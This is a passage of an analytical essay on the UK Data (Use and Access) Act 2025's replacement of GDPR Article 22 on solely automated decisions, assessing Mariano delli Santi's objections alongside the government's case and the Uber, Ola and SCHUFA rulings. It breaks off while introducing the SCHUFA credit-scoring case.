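# Mariano delli Santi's defence of Article 22: the UK dispute over solely automated decisions

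## What Article 22 said, what replaced it, and why the government changed it

Under Article 22 of the UK GDPR, an organisation could not use an automated system to make important decisions about people, such as rejecting a job applicant or refusing credit, without real human involvement unless one of three exceptions applied. The UK GDPR is the general data protection law that the UK kept from EU law after Brexit and has since amended. In 2025 Parliament replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. They allow most such decisions as long as the organisation has certain safeguards in place.

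Ministers, the technology industry and the data protection regulator supported the change, while digital rights groups, legal charities and some peers opposed it. One opponent was Mariano delli Santi, Legal and Policy Officer at Open Rights Group (ORG), a UK digital rights organisation. He supports the group's litigation and advocacy on data protection and artificial intelligence, and has advised the UK government on privacy and inclusion in its One Login identity scheme, according to his staff profile (Open Rights Group, *Mariano delli Santi*). In *Briefing*, a paper for MPs, delli Santi (2025) argued that the Bill removed important protections. He wanted Parliament instead to extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions, where a system's output informs or steers a person who takes a real part in deciding.

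### The old Article 22

The old Article 22, which the law firm Fieldfisher reproduces online in *Automated individual decision making, including profiling*, opens with a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applied only when an organisation made a decision about a particular person, made it solely by automated processing, and the decision had a legal effect on that person or an effect of similar weight. Automated processing could include profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work. The article did not cover a system that recommended films, because its choices had too little effect on people, or one that sorted benefit claims for an official who then studied each file, because a person made the decision.

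The exceptions came next. An organisation could take a solely automated significant decision if:

- the decision was necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and answers for it;
- domestic law required or authorised the decision and also laid down suitable safeguards; or
- the person had given explicit consent.

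An organisation that used the contract or consent exception had to at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions authorised by law had separate safeguards in section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The organisation had to tell the person in writing that the decision was automated, and the person then had a month to ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision involving a human.

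A stricter rule covered special category data, which the law treats as sensitive, such as data about health, ethnicity, religion or political opinions. Even when one of the three exceptions applied, the controller could base the decision on such data only if the person had explicitly consented to its use or the use served a substantial public interest. Both cases also required suitable protections.

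In the *Information Commissioner's response to the Data (Use and Access) (DUA) Bill*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, described Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, although it took the form of a right. On that reading, an organisation without an exception was in breach from the moment it took a decision covered by Article 22, even if the person affected never invoked the right or found out about the decision.

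Article 22 did not define "solely" or list the decisions that were significant enough for it to apply. Both gaps matter to the argument for reform.

### Articles 22A to 22D

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the DUA Act) removed the old article and put four in its place.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant effect, which is the old test in slightly different words. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The article sets no threshold, so heavy reliance on profiling counts against the organisation but does not by itself make the decision solely automated.

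Article 22B contains what remains of the prohibition. A controller may now take a solely automated significant decision unless one of two bars applies.

The first bar applies to decisions based even partly on special category data. A controller can still make such a decision if the person explicitly consents to the use of all the personal data behind it. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the use of the special category data must meet the substantial public interest test. This is close to the old rule, so people whose special category data is used in a decision keep most of the protection they had.

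The second bar is new and involves the lawful basis that every use of personal data requires, chosen from a list in Article 6 of the UK GDPR. One basis, legitimate interests, is popular with businesses because it does not depend on consent, but the organisation must weigh its own interest against the effect on the people concerned. The DUA Act added a variant called "recognised legitimate interests" (Article 6(1)(ea)), which lets organisations skip that weighing for a fixed list of purposes. The law firm Wiggin gives the detection and prevention of crime and the safeguarding of vulnerable people as examples in *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 come into force*. The ICO observed that the government has, in effect, done the balancing in advance.

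Under Article 22B, a controller that relies on this shortcut, even in part, may not take a solely automated significant decision. Neither consent nor a contract removes this ban. For example, a bank that uses the crime prevention entry on the list to process a customer's data cannot let a system alone close the customer's account. It can do so if it relies on ordinary legitimate interests instead, but then it must carry out the weighing exercise and be ready to defend the result.

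Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and these apply to every solely automated significant decision that uses personal data, including a decision that has passed the special category test. The controller must have measures in place that:

- give the person information about such decisions taken about them;
- enable the person to make representations;
- enable the person to obtain human intervention; and
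- enable the person to contest the decision.

Three of the four safeguards in Article 22C repeat the old minimum. The duty to inform is new for decisions based on contract or consent, although other parts of the UK GDPR already required some notice of automated decisions. Unlike the old section 14, Article 22C does not require anything to be in writing or set a time limit.

Article 22D empowers the Secretary of State to make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which kinds of decision are similarly significant. The Secretary of State may also add safeguards, specify how and when controllers must provide the existing ones, and specify measures that do not meet the requirements. Regulations about safeguards cannot amend Article 22C. All regulations under Article 22D need the approval of both Houses of Parliament. A future minister could use the first two powers to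 bring more decisions within the safeguards or to take some out.

Section 80 also rewrote the parallel rules for the police and the intelligence services. A police force can set aside the safeguards where, for example, they would obstruct an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is looser. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them, so a decision would seem to fall outside the rules on automated decisions if someone had that opportunity but did not use it.

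### A rejected job applicant under both rules

Suppose a retailer advertises a warehouse job and receives 900 applications. It uses a tool that scores each CV out of 100 and emails a rejection to everyone below 60. Nobody at the retailer looks at the rejected CVs. One applicant scores 54, based on her work history, qualifications and postcode. The tool has used no special category data.

The old Article 22 covered the retailer's rejections because no person took part in the decision and a rejection was significant enough. Recital 71 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs that accompany the articles, gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The retailer therefore needed an exception. No law required or authorised it to sift CVs by machine. It could have asked for explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and an applicant who has to consent in order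 to be considered has little freedom to refuse.

Only the contract exception remained, and the two sides would have disagreed about whether it applied. The retailer would have said that it could not sensibly hire from a pool of 900 without automation, so the decision was necessary for entering into a contract. The applicant would have replied that a recruiter could read 900 short CVs, or at least those near the cut-off, and that the tool was merely convenient. If she was right, the retailer broke the law when it rejected her, whether or not she complained, because it had to establish an exception or put a recruiter into the process before it switched the tool on. If the retailer was right, it still had to offer her human intervention and a way to contest the result.

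Under the new articles, the argument about necessity no longer arises. The tool used no special category data, so the first bar in Article 22B does not apply. Filling a warehouse job does not involve crime prevention or safeguarding, so the retailer will rely on another lawful basis, probably ordinary legitimate interests, and the second bar does not apply either. The retailer may therefore reject her automatically, but it breaks the rule if it fails to provide the safeguards, for instance by never telling her about the automated decision, or by running the same CV through the same tool again and calling that a review.

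The retailer still has to set up the safeguards and inform her first. She then has to notice the information, ask for a person to look at her application, and tell that person what the score missed. If she does none of this, the rejection stands and the retailer has complied with Article 22C. In the Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, said the Bill would make individuals responsible for enforcing their rights, where companies had previously had to show why automation was permissible.

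The outcome depends on the type of data more than on the harm. If the tool had also marked the applicant down for a career gap that she had attributed to illness, the decision would have rested partly on health data and the first bar would have applied. Using her sex or nationality would not trigger that bar, because neither is special category data, though discrimination law would still apply. Littler, an employment law firm, concludes that the change makes automated decisions "significantly easier" for employers in the UK than in the EU.

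### From the 2021 consultation to February 2026

The reform took more than four years and continued through a change of government. According to the ICO, it began in 2021 with a public consultation titled *Data: A New Direction*. The Conservative government then introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill in 2022. That Bill was still before Parliament in March 2024, and its clause 14 already contained a version of Article 22D. In committee that month, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024), Clement-Jones moved an amendment to let ministers add safeguards but not remove or vary them. The enacted Article 22D bans regulations that amend Article 22C, which achieves much of what he wanted.

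Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public from AI harms* reports that the government dropped the earlier Bill in the "wash-up", the few days before an election when the parties agree which bills to hurry through. The new Labour government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill on 24 October 2024. The new Bill left out several of the earlier Bill's proposals, including cuts to the rules on how organisations show that they comply with the law, but kept the replacement of Article 22 as clause 80.

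Peers contested the clause but did not change it. Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to delete it. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative who had worked on the previous Bill, proposed that automated decisions involving AI should be made with regard to principles such as fairness, transparency and redress. The Lords rejected his amendment on 21 January 2025 by 112 votes to 79, as UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records. The Bill received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, and the government had planned to bring its main data protection changes into force about six months later, according to its guidance page, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*. A minister signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* Regulations on 29 January 2026, and section 80 took effect on 5 February. The new rules apply only to decisions taken from that date, so an applicant whom a tool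 rejected in January 2026 can still rely on the old Article 22.

The EU's own Article 22 remains in force unchanged. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would move the article away from what the campaign network EDRi (2026) calls a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May 2026, kept the right but would let firms automate a contract decision that a human could also take. Final negotiations await the European Parliament's position, which is due in February 2027 according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

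### The case for the change

The government's main complaint about Article 22 was that organisations could not tell what it allowed. When Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister who took the Bill through the Lords, opened the second reading on 19 November 2024, she said that the rules were "unclear, which holds us back" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024)). She said organisations did not know with confidence when they could take solely automated decisions, or which safeguards applied when they did.

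The CV example partly supports her view. Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether a tool was "necessary" for a contract, and an employer that guessed wrong had broken the law with every rejection. A cautious employer would avoid the tool, while a less scrupulous one would have a member of staff click "approve" on each result and claim that a human had decided. Jones referred to the second response when she complained of "hollow attempts at token human involvement". A token reviewer costs money without protecting anyone, and the applicant also loses the safeguards, because the organisation can say that the decision was never solely automated.

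Under the new articles, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, so an organisation can no longer avoid the rules by having someone rubber-stamp an automated decision. Organisations also have less reason to hide that a decision is automated, because admitting it now means taking on a set of duties, whereas before it likely meant admitting a breach. This is probably the strongest part of the government's argument, because the change offers something to applicants as well as employers.

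It is also incomplete, because the DUA Act makes it much clearer when a solely automated decision is lawful but leaves open how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Clement-Jones pressed the government on this. By his account in Parallel Parliament, Jones resisted putting a definition in the Bill and preferred to let the Secretary of State settle the matter in regulations. Organisations that used to argue about the exceptions therefore now argue about what counts as "meaningful" human involvement, and they have to look to ICO guidance on that.

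Supporters also expected the reform to spread useful automation. Under the old article, a controller had to base its decision on contract, legal authority or explicit consent. The new article lets controllers rely on legitimate interests, which the ICO regarded as its most significant effect. For example, a payment firm may need to block a suspicious transfer within seconds. It cannot ask a suspected fraudster for explicit consent, there may be no law that authorises the specific decision, and the person behind the transfer may not be its customer. If the block had a serious enough effect on that person, the firm might have had no clear ground for it under the old article. Now the firm can weigh its interests against that person's, block the transfer, and offer a human review afterwards.

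techUK, the trade association for the UK technology industry, made fraud detection central to its briefing on clause 80. It cited an estimate by the Department for Work and Pensions that algorithmic models for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save around £1.6 billion by 2030–31. It argued that automated systems apply the same rules to everyone, which reduces the variation between one official and the next and makes it easier for an organisation to review its own practice. It also pointed to the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which used automation to sort and digitise paper letters and cut the turnaround time by 90%.

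Several of these examples would have been lawful under the old article. Sorting letters, speeding up logins and personalising services are not significant decisions about anyone, and techUK lists the last two among the low-risk uses that it says make up most automated decision-making. The reform helps with such uses only if organisations had been avoiding them because they were unsure what the old article allowed. That is plausible, but techUK offers no evidence of how often it happened. The fraud savings are an estimate for detection models, and using a model to flag claims for an official to investigate did not require clause 80 either. techUK also expected benefits from combining automated decisions with recognised legitimate interests, but the second bar in Article 22B rules that out for significant decisions.

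The government's figures do not separate out the economic effect of the automated decisions clause. Jones told the Lords that the Bill would generate £10 billion over ten years. She attributed £4.3 billion of economic benefit over a decade to digital identity checks and more than £400 million a year to a digital map of underground pipes and cables.

The last argument for the change is that people keep adequate protection without a general prohibition. techUK considered the Bill proportionate to risk because organisations could automate low-stakes decisions freely, but for mortgage and employment decisions they had to inform people and let them contest the result with a human. The association accepted that AI can amplify existing inequalities and said a right to human review of significant decisions was essential to public confidence.

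The regulator, the ICO, took a similar view. After the Lords debates, its *Information Commissioner's updated response to the Data (Use and Access) (DUA) Bill* repeated that clause 80 struck "a good balance" between the benefits of automation and extra protection for sensitive data. The rest of data protection law continues to apply, including the principles of fairness and transparency. An employer that relies on legitimate interests must still be able to show that the effect on applicants does not outweigh those interests. The retailer that rejected the applicant could therefore comply fully with Article 22C and still act unlawfully if its tool treated people unfairly. The government also said that organisations must comply with the Equality Act, and promised to require the ICO to write a code of practice on solely automated decisions and AI.

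Delli Santi does not accept that these protections make up for the lost prohibition. The Commissioner acknowledged that many others shared this concern and wanted to keep the general ban as an important safeguard, given the risks of solely automated decisions, but he left the choice to Parliament.

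## Delli Santi's case against the replacement

Delli Santi's central complaint was that the new articles leave people to police systems that only the organisation using them can inspect. His employer, Open Rights Group, had made much the same case against the Conservative version of the reform in its 2022 analysis, *The UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. Delli Santi put the case to the House of Lords under his own name in *Data Use and Access Bill* in November 2024, and repeated it almost word for word in his briefing for MPs three months later. Three of his points answer arguments that, by his account, the government made at a ministerial roundtable: that the change would spread the use of AI, that it would make the safeguards clearer, and that people could still opt out through a separate right to object.

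*DUA Bill*, delli Santi's (2025) written evidence to the Commons committee, also from February 2025, concentrates on the regulator, ministers' powers and the use of personal data to train AI models. It mentions automated decisions only among the matters that had worried politicians in the EU.

### The burden of scrutiny

Delli Santi argued that Clause 80 would require individuals to "scrutinise, contest and assert their rights" against decisions by systems outside their reach or control. Open Rights Group had argued in 2022 that it is unfair to make the people affected check a system, because only the organisation that deploys it can control and monitor it.

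The rejected warehouse applicant knows what is in her own CV, but not how much weight the tool gave her postcode, how it scored the other 899 applicants, or how often it is wrong. The retailer could test whether the tool undervalues a particular qualification, but no single applicant could see that pattern.

She can still correct some mistakes without understanding the tool. Article 22C entitles her to information about the decision and to human intervention, and she can tell the recruiter that the score ignored her forklift licence. The argument is therefore stronger for systematic faults than for individual errors. The old Article 22 also left people to contest decisions themselves once an organisation had a valid contract or consent exception, but far more decisions can now reach that stage without the organisation first having to justify automating them.

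Delli Santi thought other parts of the Bill would make automated decisions harder to contest. When someone asked an organisation for a copy of their data, Clause 78 required only a "reasonable and proportionate search". He argued that this would reward firms whose AI systems make personal data difficult to retrieve. He overstated the point when he wrote that these firms could ignore such requests, since they must still make a reasonable search. But the applicant may need that data to challenge her score.

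If the retailer turns her down again, she can complain to the ICO. According to a freedom of information response that delli Santi cited in his committee evidence, the ICO took "regulatory action" on one of the 25,582 data protection complaints it received in 2024. That figure does not show how many complaints the ICO resolved informally. In *Analysis of the Draft UK Adequacy Decision*, delli Santi (2025) later quoted figures from David Erdos, a data protection scholar at Cambridge. The share of complainants who heard nothing within three months rose from about 15% in 2023–24 to 70% in 2024–25, while the number of UK GDPR investigations fell from 285 to 43.

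If an applicant is unhappy with the ICO's response, the Information Tribunal can examine only whether the ICO followed the right procedure. To challenge the substance, she would need a judicial review, which is slow and expensive. A company that receives a fine or an enforcement notice can appeal to the same tribunal on the merits.

This supports his view that individual challenge is a weak safeguard. It also weakens the case for the old article, because a prohibition does little good if the regulator rarely enforces it. The old rule's advantage was that organisations that obeyed the law without waiting for a complaint would not switch the system on.

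### The type of data and the severity of the harm

Open Rights Group called it "irrational" to keep the prohibition mainly for special category data. The group argued that a system can change someone's life without using such data, so restrictions should depend on a decision's risk and impact. This is the organisation's argument more than delli Santi's, because his signed briefings mention the special category exception but do not develop the objection.

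The objection is a good one. An employer can let a system dismiss a driver based on delivery times and customer ratings, if the safeguards are in place. An insurer that uses health data to raise a premium must meet the stricter rule, even though the driver loses more. When the government published the Bill, Open Rights Group listed dismissals, pay, visas and benefits among the decisions that organisations could now automate.

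"Irrational" is still too strong. Articles 22A to 22D apply only to significant decisions, so the effect on the person does count, but only as a threshold. Once a decision meets that threshold, the law does not distinguish between a higher premium and a lost job. There is also a reason to treat special category data differently, because it exposes people to discrimination. The old article already had a stricter rule for such data, which Parliament kept when it removed the general restriction.

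A defender of the new rule could add that organisations can check what type of data they use more easily than they can grade harms, and that grading harms would bring back the uncertainty the government wanted to end. But data type is an imperfect guide even to discrimination, because a tool that uses postcodes can disadvantage an ethnic group without using data on ethnicity. Even if the Equality Act forbids this, someone has to discover it first.

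### The cost of mistakes and public trust

Delli Santi predicted that weaker rules would give organisations less reason to invest in safe systems, because they could more easily "transfer externalities onto the individuals", leaving other people to suffer the harm caused by their mistakes. He also predicted that unfair decisions would erode public trust over time and so hold back the AI adoption that ministers wanted.

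The warehouse example shows how the first prediction could come true. Suppose the tool rejects 700 applicants, 70 of them by mistake, and one in ten of those rejected asks for a review. The retailer then has 70 applications to review. If those wrongly rejected ask at the same rate as the rest, it can correct seven errors. The other 63 people lose their chance of the job. This costs the retailer nothing, so it has little reason to buy a better tool as long as it still finds enough good staff.

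A recruiter reading 900 CVs would also make mistakes, and Article 22C would not give anyone a right to have those mistakes reviewed. So whether applicants are worse off depends on how the tool's error rate compares with the recruiter's, and delli Santi gives no figures on this. His argument is strongest where an organisation loses little by getting a decision wrong and few people ask for a review.

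Delli Santi gives less evidence for his prediction that weaker rules would reduce trust and adoption. The automated decisions section of his briefings cites sources for court cases, recruitment tools and benefit fraud algorithms, but none for this prediction. In 2022 Open Rights Group had quoted an Ada Lovelace Institute review that found "consistent evidence of public support for more and better regulation". People can want stricter rules and still use a service that lacks them, so the finding does not show that adoption would fall. A joint letter to the Commons committee, also titled *Data Use and Access Bill*, warned of the same damage to public confidence and adoption.

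Applicants and benefit claimants often cannot choose whether to deal with an automated system, so it is harder to assume that adoption depends on their trust. Unlike a bank customer, a benefit claimant who distrusts the system cannot switch to another provider. Delli Santi expected the effect "in the long term", and the new rules have applied only since February 2026, so there has been little time to test his prediction.

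### Whether the new articles add anything

Ministers said clause 80 made it clearer when safeguards applied. Delli Santi replied that the new articles added no safeguards or clarity, and so only removed protection.

That is not quite right, since Article 22A put the test of meaningful human involvement into the statute. He may have seen no gain because his organisation's 2022 analysis had already read Article 22 as requiring meaningful human intervention.

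The wider duty to inform people is also a gain, although it is partly offset by the loss of written notice for decisions authorised by law. The ban on relying on recognised legitimate interests for automated decisions compensates for nothing, because the same Act created that legal basis. Delli Santi's weaker claim, that nothing in the new articles makes up for the lost prohibition, is easier to defend than his claim that they add nothing.

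Delli Santi also doubted that the government's real aim was clarity. In posts during the committee debate on the clause, he complained that the government called its changes "clarifications" but Baroness Jones had rejected every amendment that would have clarified the law without restricting the right. But one of those amendments would have extended Article 22 to predominantly automated decisions, which would have changed the law's scope as well as clarifying it. His criticism is stronger on the meaning of human involvement, which she preferred to leave to regulations.

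### The right to object

According to delli Santi, ministers also said that people could still opt out of automated decisions under Article 21 of the UK GDPR, the right to object. He called this incorrect because the Article 22 right was "unconditional", whereas an organisation could override an Article 21 objection on the basis of its own interests. In his view, the individual would have to justify the objection and prove that it should prevail.

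He was wrong about who has to prove what. Under *Article 21 Right to object*, the person must give grounds relating to "his or her particular situation". The controller must then stop using the data unless it "demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests, rights and freedoms, or needs the data for legal claims. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, explains the EU version in the same way in *The right to object to processing of personal data*, stating that a controller must stop after a valid objection unless it can provide compelling reasons to continue.

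If the warehouse applicant objects to automated scoring because the tool cannot interpret her foreign qualifications, the retailer has to justify scoring her anyway. Saving a recruiter's time may not be a compelling enough reason. The retailer must also draw her attention to her right to object, separately from other information, no later than its first communication with her, so she may be able to object before the tool runs.

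His conclusion is still sound, because Article 21 leaves several gaps:

- She has to act first and explain what is particular about her situation. A general preference for a human decision may not be enough.
- The organisation can win the argument. Only an objection to direct marketing obliges it to stop regardless of its reasons.
- The article covers data that an organisation uses for a public task or for legitimate interests. It does not cover data used on the basis of consent, a contract or a legal obligation, so a borrower whose bank relies on a contract has no right to object under Article 21.

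Delli Santi did not mention the limit on which data the article covers, although it is probably the best evidence for his view. The government's argument holds for only some automated decisions, and an organisation may have some choice of lawful basis.

"Unconditional" also needs qualifying, because earlier in the same briefing he had written that Article 22 was "not an absolute prohibition" and listed its exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law. The statements are consistent if he meant that, where no exception applied, people did not have to give a reason and the organisation could not put its own interests first. Where an exception did apply, the organisation could automate the decision and the person could only ask for a review afterwards. He also described the contract exception as a choice by the individual, who "can decide" to enter into a contract that requires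 automation, although job and loan applicants often have little real choice.

### Ministers' powers

In 2022 Open Rights Group warned that the Conservative Bill would let the Secretary of State exclude decisions from the new rules and "amend or omit the safeguards" in Article 22C. Delli Santi was still arguing in February 2025 that ministers would be able to exempt systems from the few remaining safeguards.

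The enacted power is narrower than the one ORG described. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, regulations about safeguards cannot amend Article 22C, so a minister cannot use them to abolish the right to contest a decision while leaving everything else in place. The parallel power over police decisions has no such express ban, but it provides only for adding to the safeguards or tightening them.

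Ministers can still reach much the same result through the definitions, so delli Santi's warning was justified on this point. If regulations treated an official who approves results in batches as meaningfully involved, those decisions would no longer be solely automated and Article 22C would not apply to them. Ministers can also declare that a type of decision does not have a "similarly significant" effect. Of the two powers, only the one over human involvement covers decisions with a legal effect, such as refusing someone a benefit they are legally entitled to.

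The government answered that both Houses must approve any such regulations. Delli Santi responded during the Lords debate that this was "not a safeguard", because Parliament had not rejected a statutory instrument, the form in which ministers make regulations, since the mid-1970s. In his February briefing, he said that the House of Commons had rejected none since 1979. He used the same statistic in his committee evidence against the powers in clauses 70 and 71, which concern lawful bases and the reuse of data. By September, he was citing the Institute for Government and distinguishing between two parliamentary procedures. The Commons last rejected an instrument that needed its active approval, as regulations under Article 22D do, in 1978. The 1979 date is for instruments that become law unless Parliament objects.

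He also described how little time MPs spend on them. A committee may debate an instrument for up to 90 minutes but usually takes much less, and the whole House then votes on another day without debate. The absence of defeats shows that the approval requirement is unlikely to stop a determined minister. It does not prove that approval is worthless, since ministers may withdraw or rewrite regulations that would fail, and governments with a majority seldom lose votes on bills either. A court could strike down regulations that went beyond the power, but Article 22D gives ministers wide discretion by letting them decide what "is, or is not, to be taken to be" meaningful involvement.

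Section 74 of the Act also lets ministers add new kinds of special category data and decide which rules apply to them. The European Commission took this to mean that ministers could not remove or change existing categories. Delli Santi disagreed. He argued that a minister could add "membership to a political party" as a new category and then exempt it, even though the existing category of political opinions already protects such data. If he is right, ministers could use the same method to exempt data from the stricter rule in Article 22B, though he did not make this point himself. A court might well refuse to let ministers use a power to add categories as a power to remove them.

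### The warning about EU adequacy

Personal data can flow freely from the EU to a country outside it if the European Commission has adopted an adequacy decision, a finding that the country's law protects data to an essentially equivalent standard. The UK has had one since 2021. In February 2025 delli Santi warned that the Bill would "open the door" to a challenge before the EU's Court of Justice. Using figures from the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, he said losing adequacy would cost UK businesses £1 billion to £1.6 billion, with a small firm paying about £10,000. He added that the loss would also disrupt the UK's trade agreement with the EU and the Windsor Framework, which governs trade involving Northern Ireland.

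In this warning, delli Santi gave equal weight to automated decisions, ministers' powers, the regulator's independence and data sharing with the police. Members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission about the weakening of Article 22, among other changes, and he reported that the Commission shared their concerns.

The Commission published a draft renewal on 22 July 2025 and concluded that UK law, as amended by the DUA Act, still met the standard. Delli Santi replied that this was "at least dubious" and that the Commission had severely underestimated the changes. The twelve chapters of his full analysis cover subjects including fundamental rights, special category data and transfers to other countries, but none deals with the replacement of Article 22. A shorter companion paper, *Draft UK Adequacy Decision* (delli Santi, 2025), mentions safeguards for automated decisions once,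 as something ministers could change by regulation. He welcomed the renewal's expiry date and proposed a mechanism to shield EU data from UK rules in particular fields. He also acknowledged that ministers could use their new powers to reverse the worst of the changes.

In December 2025 the Commission renewed the UK's adequacy decisions until December 2031, so the losses delli Santi warned of have not occurred. His prediction, however, was about the Court of Justice, which has twice annulled the Commission's adequacy decisions for the United States. Anyone who challenged the renewal because of the replacement of Article 22 would have to explain why the replacement takes the UK below the EU standard when the Commission has proposed loosening the EU's own Article 22.

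## What the employment, credit and welfare cases show

Delli Santi called Article 22 of the UK GDPR "a highly effective right". In *The Data Use and Access Bill* (2025), his briefing for MPs, he wrote that it had protected workers from unfair wage deductions and dismissals, and other people from unfair credit scoring. He cited rulings by a Dutch court and the EU Court of Justice, which both applied Article 22 of the EU GDPR. That article has almost the same wording as the old UK one, so the rulings show what such a rule can do, but not how well it worked in the UK.

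### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers, most of them British, had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers sued in the Netherlands because the companies controlled their data there. In one case, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. In the other two, drivers wanted their data and an explanation of how the companies set fares, allocated rides and scored drivers for the risk of fraud.

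Uber said that software had only picked out suspicious behaviour and that two members of its risk team had made the final decision. The court rejected this for three of the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, says that Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked the three for their side. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber had also failed to make clear the staff's qualifications. The court concluded that the human role was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court Chambers notes that this overturned the lower court's finding. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview before closing the account.

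This part of the ruling supports delli Santi's argument. Ministers complained that organisations could get round the old Article 22 with a token reviewer, but the court treated the decisions as solely automated even though two employees had supposedly approved each one.

The drivers' victory was narrower than delli Santi suggested. All three rulings decided requests for information under Article 15 of the EU GDPR, as the legal scholar Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023). The court held that the right to an explanation covers only significant decisions that are solely automated, so it had to establish whether Article 22 applied before it could order the companies to explain anything. It then required them to disclose which factors the systems considered and roughly how much each counted, and it did not let them withhold everything as a trade secret. Uber did not fully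 comply, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The joint letter to the Commons committee went further than delli Santi and said the court had found automated dismissals, pay setting and pay docking all unlawful. BDK Advokati also reads the judgment as finding that the three dismissals breached Article 22. But the court did not ban the automated decisions on pay and the allocation of rides; it required the companies to explain them.

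The evidence on wage deductions is similar. Ola's system deducted money from drivers' pay when it classified a ride as invalid. In 2021 a lower court in Amsterdam held that these deductions affected drivers significantly, and it ordered Ola to give drivers the main criteria so that they could check whether a deduction was correct (EU Law Analysis, 2021). Drivers could use that information to claim the money back, but the court ordered only an explanation.

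One court ordered Uber to take drivers back, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. This case comes closest to what delli Santi described, but Uber had not appeared to defend the claim, so the court gave a default judgment without testing Uber's account of how it made the decisions.

Under Articles 22A to 22D, the three drivers would probably still have had a good case. A UK court would ask whether the risk team had been meaningfully involved, and the same evidence would suggest that it had not. Uber could still have closed the accounts automatically, as long as it did not rely on the new recognised legitimate interest in preventing crime, but it would have owed the drivers the safeguards in Article 22C. It had told them that the decision was final and given no details of what they had done, which would be hard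 to reconcile with a duty to let people respond and contest the result. The drivers would lose only the argument that Uber should not have let software make the decision at all.

### The 2026 fine

Stronger evidence for delli Santi's argument came eighteen months after his briefing for MPs. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under the EU GDPR so far (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022.

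Uber's software suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to increase the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the regulator, permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, says these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process.

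Uber disputes much of this, saying that it never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and no court had given a final decision by October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine may well be reduced. PPC Land, a trade publication, cites an analysis that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines that regulators have announced under the EU GDPR has been annulled by courts or is being challenged by companies.

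Even if the fine is upheld, it does more to deter other companies than to help the drivers. It came at least four years after the events, Uber had already stopped the practice, and none of the money goes to people who lost income. A Swiss digital rights group is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

The UK's new rules would make the most difference in this case. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. Under Article 22C, a human can review them afterwards. A UK regulator could still penalise Uber for failing to inform drivers, or for giving them no real way to contest a suspension, but not simply for letting software suspend them. Uber says its policies do let drivers dispute suspensions. If that was true at the time, it could be a good defence in the UK. Under the EU article, it would help only if Uber could first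 show that an exception applied.

The timing of the review matters to a driver. If the system suspends a driver on a Friday evening and a member of staff clears them on Monday, the driver loses a weekend's earnings even if the company provided every safeguard in Article 22C.

Another case, a collective claim in the Netherlands, could test how far the EU article applies to routine decisions at work. WIE International, the foundation bringing the claim, argues that Uber breaches the article each time its system sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses which driver gets the ride. In the UK, the dispute would be about safeguards, and it is hard to see how a company could offer a useful human review of every fare.

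### SCHUFA and automated lending

Delli Santi's credit example is a December 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice, case C-634/21. It concerned SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score asked the agency how it had calculated it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the details secret.

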